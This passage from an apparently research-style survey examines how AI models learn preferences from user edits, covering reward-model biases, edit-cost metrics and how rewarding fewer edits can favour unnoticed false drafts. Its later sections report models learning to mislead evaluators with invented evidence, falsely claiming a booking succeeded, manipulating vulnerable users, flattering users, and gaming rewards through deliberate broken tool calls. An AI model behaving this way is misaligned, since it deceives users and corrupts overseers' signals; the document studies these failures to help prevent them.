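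The equivalent for text would be a series of versions of the same sentence. A user who dislikes sales talk could order six versions from "We are beyond thrilled to announce our revolutionary update" to "The update is out", which would give the assistant 15 pairwise comparisons. The assistant could write the versions itself and ask the user only to put them in order. Ordering them would take more effort than saying "less sales talk", so it would be most useful for qualities that the user recognises but can't name.

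### Learning without a list of features

Another approach is to have no list at all. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train neural networks that score the robot's state directly. For each correction, the loss to minimise is

−log σ(R(ξ_c) − R(ξ_r)) − average of log σ(R(ξ_c) − R(ξ̃))

where ξ_c is the corrected stretch of the path, ξ_r is the original stretch, and each ξ̃ is a smooth random variation of the corrected one. The first term treats the correction as better than the original, as in coactive learning. The second also treats it as better than its close neighbours, which gives the networks many more examples from a single correction.

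Mehta and Losey train three networks separately and average their scores. When the networks' scores for two paths conflict, the robot is uncertain and can ask the person which path they prefer. In a simulation with two tasks, a robot that received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings performed about as well as a method that was given all the relevant features in advance. The robot did worse when all six inputs were of one kind.

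The second term would be risky for text. Randomly bending a carefully corrected path usually doesn't improve it, but a slightly changed version of an edited sentence may be just as good. If the user writes "Call me", the assistant shouldn't learn that "Give me a call" is worse.

### Many features and few edits

A large language model rarely lacks a concept such as politeness or certainty. When it can't explain an edit, it more likely lacks a fact, for example that the final accounts have arrived or that the recipient hates exclamation marks. A confidence test would be useful here, because the right response to such an edit is often to leave the model's style unchanged.

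But the more features a learner has, the harder it is for the test to find an edit that none of them explains. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. Suppose a model can measure 5,000 properties unrelated to what the user wants, and each edit has an even chance of raising any one of them. After ten edits, about five of these properties will have risen every time by chance. After 20 edits, the chance that even one has risen every time is about 1 in 200. In practice, many properties of text rise and fall together, as brevity and bluntness do, so the model would need more edits than this, and more varied ones.

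Bobu and colleagues tried their test only on robot arms, and none of the methods for text described earlier has a full equivalent. PREDICT comes closest because it drops a preference if the user's other texts don't support it. But it checks one preference at a time and doesn't test whether the user had some other kind of reason for what they wrote. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) normally treat every edit as if w were 1. DPO is moved most by the edits that the model ranks in the wrong order. These may be the best evidence that the model is wrong about the user, or they may reflect facts the model was never given. CoRLL worked despite many wrong pairs, but those were probably mild errors, not edits made for unrelated reasons.

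One possible test for text is to infer a description of a user's preferences from most of their edits, then measure how much more probable it makes the remaining edits. Suppose a doctor usually shortens an assistant's draft notes, and in one note also adds a potassium result. The description "prefers short sentences" might make a shortened sentence in another note five times as probable, but it wouldn't help predict the potassium result. The model could explain the addition perfectly with "include a potassium result", but that description wouldn't predict the doctor's edits to other patients' notes.

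The designers would also have to decide how large an improvement in probability counts as an explanation. Bobu and colleagues could set their scale because they had told people what to correct. For text, the designers would need edits whose reasons they knew, including some unrelated to style.

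## When does a learner pick up only surface changes?

A model may learn a style from an edit even when designers know that the edit had nothing to do with style. Suppose an online shop's assistant drafts "We're thrilled to guarantee delivery by Friday!" An employee changes this to "We expect delivery by Friday" because the courier doesn't guarantee dates. The edit removes a false promise, but it also makes the sentence shorter and calmer.

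A surface change alters the wording or layout of a text and leaves its meaning and quality the same. Replacing the exclamation mark with a full stop is a surface change. Replacing "guarantee" with "expect" isn't, because the shop now promises less. A model does nothing wrong by learning a surface preference if that is all the user has, as with someone who simply likes bullet points. The trouble starts when the user had another reason for the edit and the model misses it. This can happen in three ways:

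| Failure | What the assistant learns | A later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the exact words | Write "expect" instead of "guarantee" | "Your parcel will definitely arrive on Monday." |
| Learning a cue that accompanied the reason | Write short, calm sentences | "We guarantee Monday delivery." |
| Applying the preference in the wrong context | Never sound certain | "We expect that we have refunded you," although the shop has confirmed the payment |

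A robot that follows its bent path without updating its weights is copying in the same sense. Copying is easy to miss, because an assistant that has learned only to swap the two words will make the right change if the shop asks for the same email again.

### Why edit cost misleads

Most studies of user edits measure success by edit cost, usually an edit distance. This number doesn't measure what the changes do.

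Take the sentence "The office will close on Friday, the engineer will come on Saturday, and staff should work from home until Monday." A user turns it into three bullet points: "Office closes on Friday", "Engineer comes on Saturday" and "Staff to work from home until Monday". The table compares this with two other edits, counting each bullet mark as a word and ignoring punctuation and capitals:

| Edit | Edit cost in words | Effect on meaning |
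|---|---|---|
| "The drug is safe for children" becomes "The drug is not safe for children" | 1 | Reverses it |
| "Costs fell and sales rose" becomes "Sales rose and costs fell" | 4 | None |
| The sentence about the office becomes three bullet points | 8 | None |

A 100-word paragraph edited like the last example would score 40. By this measure, an assistant that learned to use bullet points there would improve 40 times as much as one that learned to state correctly whether the drug is safe.

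Edit distance is also only loosely related to how good a draft was. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 18 professional writers to edit AI-written paragraphs and then rate each original from 1 to 10. Lower-rated paragraphs tended to get more editing, but the correlation was only −0.31, so the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in the amount of editing.

Measuring changes in meaning alongside edit cost would help, but the available measures are rough. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted an edit as keeping the meaning if it scored above 0.6 on an automatic similarity measure, and 70% of the 6,468 edits that were not deletions did. They chose the threshold after looking at 100 edits, and they describe the distinction as fuzzy. A more direct method would be to list the claims in each version and compare them. The edit about the drug changes one claim, and the bullet points change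 none. Yao and colleagues did something similar when they counted the medical concepts in clinicians' notes.

### Tests made mostly of style

The standard test tasks also leave out edits to facts. The nine preferences that Gao and colleagues gave their simulated user included bullet points, emojis, a casual tone and a thankful closing. Several were for brevity, which limits how much a text can contain, but none concerned which facts to include or whether they were right.

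The simulated user did not edit any draft that matched the preference, so a bulleted summary with a wrong date would probably have counted as perfect. Because Misra and colleagues adapted the same tasks, the large gains in both studies are good evidence that a model can learn style from edits, but almost no evidence that it can learn from corrections of substance.

Even a test of style can overstate how well a method works. If a language model judges the results, a generic style that it rates highly may score well for every user. A model might also guess a user's taste from a stereotype. *APM* (2026) offers a stricter test of personal style that separates real inference about a user from both shortcuts, although language models wrote its users' conversations.

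### What do professional writers change?

Skilled editors change much more than the surface of a text, even though most of their edits look small. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 74% of edits replaced one phrase with another, 18% were deletions and 8% were insertions. The most common faults were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). By the definition above, replacing a cliché is more than a surface change if it improves the writing.

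Some edits added substance that no style rule could supply. In one story, the writer replaced a mention of unsaid words floating between the characters with a specific secret: a woman hadn't told the others that her boyfriend was black. Writers made fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording in higher-rated drafts, but about as many for unnecessary explanation and missing detail, so a draft can read smoothly and still have these problems.

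Writers can also change the same passage for different reasons. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they chose to change overlapped by 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap, but by only 0.23 when the type of fault also had to match. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and rewrote it, while the third called it unnecessary and deleted it.

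The researchers then tested whether language models could edit in the same way. For each type of fault, they put 25 of the writers' edits in the prompt. The models produced a similar mix of edits, with about 65% replacements, 25% deletions and 10% insertions. But when 12 of the writers ranked the results without knowing who had edited what, they gave writer-edited paragraphs an average rank of about 1.5, model-edited ones 1.99, and the originals about 2.5.

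Showing a model which passages a writer had marked did not change its average rank, so finding the faults was not the main obstacle. The models were good at simplifying overwrought phrases but poor at adding detail. In one draft, a character's irritation turned into "a strange, disconnected calm". The writer added that the noise at least meant someone else was awake, while the model added that the repetitive thumping lulled her into a trance, which made the passage longer but revealed nothing more.

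### Does training on writers' edits help?

Those models had only seen examples in a prompt. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained models on a larger version of the same collection, with 1,282 draft paragraphs paired with their edited versions. They first trained reward models to pick the edited version from a pair and to predict the writers' ratings.

They tested these reward models on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five collections. The table shows the percentage of people's judgments that the best one agreed with. It also shows results for GPT-4o and for Pangram, a program that only estimates whether AI wrote a text.

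| Texts compared | Trained on edits | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing and human writing | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Long pieces by AI or people | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Human writing only | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

The first row shows that a model can score well without judging quality. The experts preferred the human texts, so Pangram got a perfect score just by recognising AI-written text, and a reward model could do the same. The comparison between human texts is more informative. Pangram did no better than chance there, while the reward model was right about two-thirds of the time, so it had learned something about good writing beyond how to recognise AI text. On chatbot answers, the reward model did no better than guessing.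 This may be because the public's judgments are noisier than experts', or because lessons from fiction don't carry over to ordinary questions.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find faults in a draft and rewrite them. For each of 100 drafts, the fine-tuned model wrote 20 edited versions, and they discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen surviving version and the highest-scoring one, with three writers judging each set.

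Experts gave the highest-scoring version an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft. So training on edits improved the text in their judgment, but much of the improvement came from choosing among many attempts. The random version ranked only slightly better than the draft, even though it had already passed the reward model's filter. The reward model's score was a fair guide to quality. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text about 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

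Another comparison suggests that better wording has limited benefits. The researchers gave several language models either a 30-word prompt or a detailed one of 150 to 200 words. The reward model, after further training on published human writing, gave the texts from short prompts median scores of 4.8 to 6.6. With detailed prompts, texts from the newest models of early 2025 scored about 7.0, while those by creative writing students given the same details scored 8.6. These scores are not an independent measure, since the reward model's training included work by some of the writers in the comparison. But the higher scores with detailed prompts suggest that many of the drafts lacked content, which a model cannot gain by learning to avoid clichés.

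### When training rewards length and format

Preference training often leads a model to optimise for a cue, which can be very simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four cues that reward models may favour: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated such cues using pairs of answers. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, lists, jargon or vagueness, and kept the rest as similar as possible. The models that judged the pairs preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. Across five features, their choices differed from those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases.

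People mostly liked lists too, and the reward models' ratings conflicted with people's choices on only about 15% of the pairs that tested them, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. In the reward models' training data, when one answer had jargon and the other didn't, people had chosen the one with jargon only slightly more often, 54.4% of the time. The models appear to have turned this small difference into a much stronger preference.

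A small share of the training pairs can create a bias. In an experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), 0.7% of the training pairs contained the same answer twice, once in bold, with the bold version labelled as better. Another 1.4% contained the same answer with and without a list, with the list version labelled as better. An ordinary reward model trained on this data gave bold answers the higher score 89.0% of the time and lists the higher score 92.5% of the time.

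If a user's only edit is to put a draft in bold, the original and edited versions differ only in formatting, so the model can learn only a preference for bold type. That is the right conclusion for this user, but if a company pools edits from thousands of people, a few users' habit could affect everyone's drafts.

Developers who try to remove a bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. They lengthened the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing their results. An older reward model then picked the correct answers more often, while several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove a bias toward long answers, picked them less often.

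All five models also preferred a wrong answer that was stated directly over the same answer opening with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer opened with such an expression, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A reward model with this bias might prefer the shop's false guarantee to the employee's correction.

### Separating the cue from the reason

One defence is to train on pairs that differ in only one respect. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and left the preferred answer unchanged. After training on these pairs, the reward models' preferences conflicted with people's in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference had already matched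 people's and the training pushed it too far against lists.

This method assumes that the designers know which features are worthless. With a single user they don't, because brevity may be exactly what that person wants. An assistant could instead use such pairs as questions, much as moving the laptop but not the cup shows which one a robot should avoid. For the shop's email, it could ask the employee to choose between the sentences in each row:

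| First sentence | Second sentence | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "We guarantee delivery by Friday." | "We expect delivery by Friday." | The promise |
| "We're thrilled to say we expect delivery by Friday!" | "We expect delivery by Friday." | The tone and length |

If the employee prefers the second sentence in the first row and has no preference in the second, the edit was about the promise.

Existing data can also contain cases where people's preferences go against a cue. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made from real chatbot comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. For a user who usually cuts drafts, the most useful edits may be the few that lengthen them.

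Removing one cue may only lead the model to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a penalty for long answers. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
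| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But the model's answers sounded more certain, and more of its trivia answers were wrong. Training without the penalty had left both confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words, and reward models already tend to score them lower. An assistant that learns from a user who trims every draft could similarly learn to leave out necessary warnings.

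A fixed set of test answers may not reveal whether a learner has picked up only surface changes. If the set contains no short, overconfident answers, a reward model with a length penalty could choose the better answer in every pair, but a language model trained on its scores could still start writing short, overconfident answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed set can reliably distinguish a real improvement from a shift to another bias, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer.

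As a remedy, they recommend examining what the trained model writes and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. A similar check for a writing assistant would compare drafts from before and after training, on topics the user has never edited, and count missing warnings and false claims as well as words.

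### How far should the model move?

Developers can also limit how far training takes a model from its starting version. Misra and colleagues do this by minimising

c(x, y) + β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

averaged over the model's drafts. The first term is the expected edit cost, and the second penalises drafts that the new model is much more likely to write than the old one was. As in DPO, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

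A limit affects weak cues and strong reasons differently. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, people chose an answer with a list over one without a list 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward lead of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Suppose that avoiding a false promise is worth 3 points, and that the starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers and avoids false promises in 20% of the emails where one is possible. If nothing else separates the texts, the best model under each limit behaves as follows:

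| β | Answers with lists | Emails that avoid a false promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 83% |
| 5 | 22% | 31% |

With a β of 0.1, the model turns a mild preference for lists into a nearly universal habit. With a β of 1, it mostly learns to avoid false promises and uses only a few more lists. With a β of 5, it learns little of either. The right setting depends on how much each change matters to the user, which the developer usually doesn't know.

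A limit can't help when the cue is as strong as the reason. This may happen if every correction of a false promise also shortens the email. Lamparth and colleagues used such a limit, with a β of 0.02, and their model still became overconfident. Likelihood displacement can also occur in DPO, even though DPO has a limit of this kind.

### Keeping a preference in its context

An assistant can understand a preference correctly and still use it in the wrong place. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested ten language models on 39 formal writing tasks, such as a message to a tax official. Ten fictional users each had five stored preferences, for example for jokes, emojis or bold text, and human annotators decided which of them suited each task. The table shows how often four of the models applied preferences that did and didn't suit the task, with and without an instruction to be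 selective:

| Model | Unsuitable, no instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, no instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could recall all of the preferences, so memory wasn't the problem. Extra reasoning didn't solve it either. When Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, those with it applied more of both kinds of preference.

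The instruction to be selective helped a great deal and had little downside, so an assistant that stores preference descriptions should probably include such an instruction. But the models date from 2025, and the researchers kept only cases where the right choice was clear. Many real cases are less clear, such as whether to use a joke in an email to a friendly manager. The stored preferences were also correct, whereas an assistant that infers preferences from edits will get some wrong.

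Fine-tuning can build the boundary into the model itself. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, start from a sentence of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They then collect three sets of prompts. For the shop, the feedback might be "Don't guarantee delivery dates", and the prompts might be these:

| Set | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
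| The feedback applies | Tell a customer when a parcel will arrive | Change its behaviour |
| Similar, but the feedback doesn't apply | Confirm that a parcel arrived yesterday | Answer as before |
| Unrelated | Explain how to descale a kettle | Answer as before |

For the first set, the model revises its own answers to follow the feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the revisions. For the other two sets, supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce its original answers. The quantity to minimise is

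DPO loss (feedback applies) + λ₁ · SFT loss (unrelated) + λ₂ · SFT loss (similar)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, this method followed the feedback about as well and reduced its use in the wrong contexts by 30%.

The method uses GPT-4 to infer from a sentence of feedback which situations the feedback applies to. An edit comes without such a sentence, so an assistant would first have to infer one. If it described the employee's edit as "Don't sound certain", the confirmation that a parcel had arrived would move into the first set, and the model would learn to hedge it.

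## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for being edited less?

An untouched draft is harder for the assistant to interpret than an edited one, which at least shows that something needed changing. Misra and colleagues assume that the more a user has to edit a draft, the more deficient it was, so every untouched draft counts as perfect by their measure.

Suppose a tenant asks a landlord about moving out, and an assistant drafts the reply. The lease requires two months' notice. The landlord might send the draft unchanged for any of these reasons:

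| The draft is... | What happened | What the assistant should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The reply is correct, and the landlord likes it | Write more replies like this |
| Good enough | The reply is correct but stiff, and the landlord is busy | This is acceptable, but could be better |
| Unread | The landlord looked at the first line and pressed send | Nothing |
| Wrong in a way the landlord can't see | The reply says one month, and the landlord has forgotten what the lease says | Check the lease |

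Training to minimise edits and supervised fine-tuning both reinforce all four drafts equally. Direct preference optimization doesn't use unedited drafts, so it doesn't reinforce the mistake about the lease, but it also doesn't reinforce the reply that the landlord liked.

### How a false draft can cost less than a correct one

Suppose the assistant could write either of two replies. One is correct but clumsy, and the landlord always changes 12 words to make it read better. The other is fluent but wrongly says that one month's notice is enough, and gives a moving date and a final rent payment based on that error. The landlord edits 40 words to correct the second reply if they notice the mistake, and changes nothing if they don't.

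| Reply | Chance that the landlord edits it | Words edited | Average edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but clumsy | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| Fluent but false, careful landlord | 90% | 40 | 36 |
| Fluent but false, hurried landlord | 10% | 40 | 4 |

The false reply gets less editing on average if the landlord notices the mistake less than 30% of the time. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either reply before training, and training minimises editing with the usual limit on how far the model can move (here with a β of 4). The trained model would write the false reply about 0.2% of the time with the careful landlord and 88% of the time with the hurried one. This can happen without the model aiming to deceive the landlord, because training raises the probability of drafts that get less editing.

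### What a robot learns when nobody pushes

The robot arm that learns from pushes avoids this problem because its weights change only when someone pushes it. This keeps it from learning anything false when the person looks away, but it also can't learn from a person who watches closely and is satisfied.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use both kinds of evidence. A person supervises a self-driving model car and takes over when it drives badly. The car learns a cost, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s, and always chooses the action with the lowest cost. Training pushes these costs towards three conditions:

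- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the person allowed, where B is a fixed threshold. These actions were "good enough".
- Q(s, a) > B for the car's last actions before the person took over.
- While the person is driving, the person's action costs less than any alternative.

In the experiments, the "last actions" covered 15 time steps. If the person took over after 50 steps, the first 35 counted as good enough and the last 15 as bad.

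With a physical model car, the method needed 311 samples of human driving to learn a right turn without collisions. A method that learned only from the periods when the person was driving needed 223 samples, but its car weaved jerkily. Most of its examples showed someone rescuing the car, so it had learned how to recover from bad situations but not how to avoid them.

Calling an action "good enough" also assumes less than giving it an edit cost of zero. The first condition only requires an action's cost to be below B, and doesn't push it any lower. A writing assistant could likewise treat an unedited draft as acceptable, but not necessarily better than one the user improved slightly.

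Even this modest label depends on the person paying attention. Spencer and colleagues assume that the supervisor takes over as soon as the car is no longer driving well enough. That is reasonable for someone watching a car head towards a wall, but a person reading a false sentence in an email gets no such warning. In their simulations, the car failed to learn from a supervisor who almost never stepped in. When the supervisor's judgments were inconsistent, the car's performance stopped improving early.

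A user may leave a draft alone because they weren't paying attention or because they judged its flaws small enough to accept. *RLIF* (2023), another study of robot learning, simulates a supervisor who steps in with a certain probability when the robot's action is worse than the supervisor's own by more than a set amount. The probability can stand for the user's attention and the amount for their tolerance.

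Suppose 20% of an assistant's drafts contain a serious mistake. The user corrects every mistake in the drafts they read properly, and never edits a correct draft. The share of unedited drafts that are wrong then depends on how many the user reads:

| Drafts the user reads properly | Unedited drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 0% | 20% |

Expert Intervention Learning in effect assumes the first row. A robot that learns only from pushes treats the absence of a push as if the last row were true, where an empty edit gives no information about the draft. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) falls between these. It models how people decide to intervene, then learns from both the interventions and their absence. A writing assistant would need such a model for each user, and probably for each kind of mistake.

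### Do people notice mistakes in AI drafts?

People often notice obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners writing audio descriptions, which narrate what is happening in a video for blind viewers, sometimes starting from an AI draft. They kept 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the weaker ones, by a measure that also counted changes to timing and voice.

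One of the better drafts, for an origami video, said to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors fixed it. If the landlord noticed mistakes at that rate, he or she would change about three words of the false reply on average, a quarter as many as in the correct one.

A draft can also distract people from something they would otherwise have included. Two AI drafts for a cooking video left out the baking powder, although the video displayed the instruction prominently. Of the 16 people who wrote descriptions from scratch, 14 mentioned it. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the weaker draft, which needed many other corrections, did so. The researchers picked out these few cases afterwards, so they don't show how often people miss mistakes in general.

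*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which students wrote a proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. A note on the screen warned that AI can make mistakes, but students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion still accepted 65% of the flawed ones, compared with 81% of the sound ones.

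Another group had to write a reason for each decision. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, so the requirement made them more discerning rather than more likely to reject suggestions in general. Many of the reasons were thin, such as "extra evidence always nice". The main comparison involved 129 students on one course, who had less at stake than someone sending a real proposal.

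People editing a draft can also start to write like it. One participant in Do and colleagues' study added a missing action to a description of the film *Tangled*, but kept calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft had. Tao and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards the model's. If users gradually adopt an assistant's habits, they will edit its drafts less even if the drafts don't improve.

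How much users edit a draft also depends on what they believe about it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid 297 people to edit abstracts of computer science papers, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. When editors didn't know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, they changed the AI-written ones less, often because they found those more readable. But reviewers' decisions didn't depend on the source. When editors knew the source, they made similar numbers of changes to both kinds.

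The type of edit can change too. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that when editors with at least a master's degree learned that an abstract was AI-written, the share of their editing that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points, while the share that substituted words rose by 19.

### Code and messages to patients

Programmers who check AI-written code carefully may still approve an AI's other actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did this more often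 than the rest. The findings are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

How closely people review code varies widely. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), one study found that many code changes submitted by AI get no review. Another analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A company that pooled these records would mix code that nobody had read with code that reviewers had examined closely.

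In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. An unedited draft may therefore be one that nobody sent, so a log has to record whether someone sent the draft as well as whether they edited it.

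People who do read a draft can also spend a long time correcting it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors might spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. One of them, Sarah Preum, said that AI can imitate how a doctor sounds but not how a doctor thinks.

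### When training rewards what persuades people

People's failure to notice mistakes becomes more serious if training exploits it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether models' answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems. The models had learned, for example, to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence.

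Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, an assistant that had failed to make a booking learned to tell the user it had succeeded. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem.

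A real product had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small-scale user tests before the release had looked good.

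None of these cases involved edits. An edit takes more effort than a rating and shows more about what was wrong, so a reward based on edits may be harder to game. But leaving the text unchanged takes no effort, and a model can get users to do that by being persuasive as well as by being right.

### Learning from live use at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models on what programmers do with their output. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next change, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

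0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated, and also considers the size of the suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they would have accepted roughly the same number as before, with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the accepted code was better. A plausible suggestion with a hidden bug would, if accepted, earn the same reward of 0.75 as a correct one.

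Users have to act to keep a code suggestion, whereas they have to act to change a drafted email. In an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A careless user will therefore tend to reject suggestions and accept drafts.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns user interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. In a comparison with live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

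The model also found ways to game the reward. Composer uses tools to do things like read files, and Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second case is closer to the problem with edit cost. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and it edited less often. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A writing assistant penalized only for the words users removed could similarly learn to write very short drafts, which leave little to remove.

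Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating real users than cheating a simulated test, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. Each attempt to cheat then acts as a bug report. This is a good argument for failures that users notice or that show up in monitoring, but it doesn't cover mistakes that look like good work, because nobody reports them.

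### Ways to reduce the problem

One remedy is to check a random sample of drafts, whether or not the user edited them. Suppose a reviewer compares 5% of the landlord's drafts with the lease, and training adds a penalty for each false one the reviewer finds. For the hurried landlord, the false reply then has an average loss of 4 words plus 0.05 times the penalty. The clumsy reply has a loss of 12 words, so the penalty must be above 160 words for the clumsy reply to have the lower loss. Rare, large penalties also make the training signal noisier, and Composer's is already noisy enough to need large batches of data.

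Spot checks work only if the reviewer finds the serious mistakes, and help from another AI system doesn't guarantee that. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

A company can also wait to see what happens to a text, as Cursor does when it tracks whether edits stay in the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that developers accept AI suggestions readily but eventually keep only 52% of them, so acceptance can be misleading. For the landlord, a follow-up email correcting the notice period would be strong evidence against the draft, but it might arrive two months later, after hundreds of five-hour training cycles. Survival is also imperfect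 evidence, because bad code can last for years when nobody looks at it and good code can be removed when plans change.

The most direct solution for factual errors is to check accuracy separately. If a program first compared both replies with the lease, only the correct one would be scored on how much the landlord edited it, no matter how little the landlord read. This requires a reliable source to check against, which many emails don't have.

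Edits could then be used mainly for style. The landlord can see at a glance that a reply sounds stiff, but may not remember what the lease says. Factual edits would still be valuable as reports of possible errors for someone to investigate. But separating the two is difficult, as Du and colleagues found when they trained a program to sort edits by purpose.

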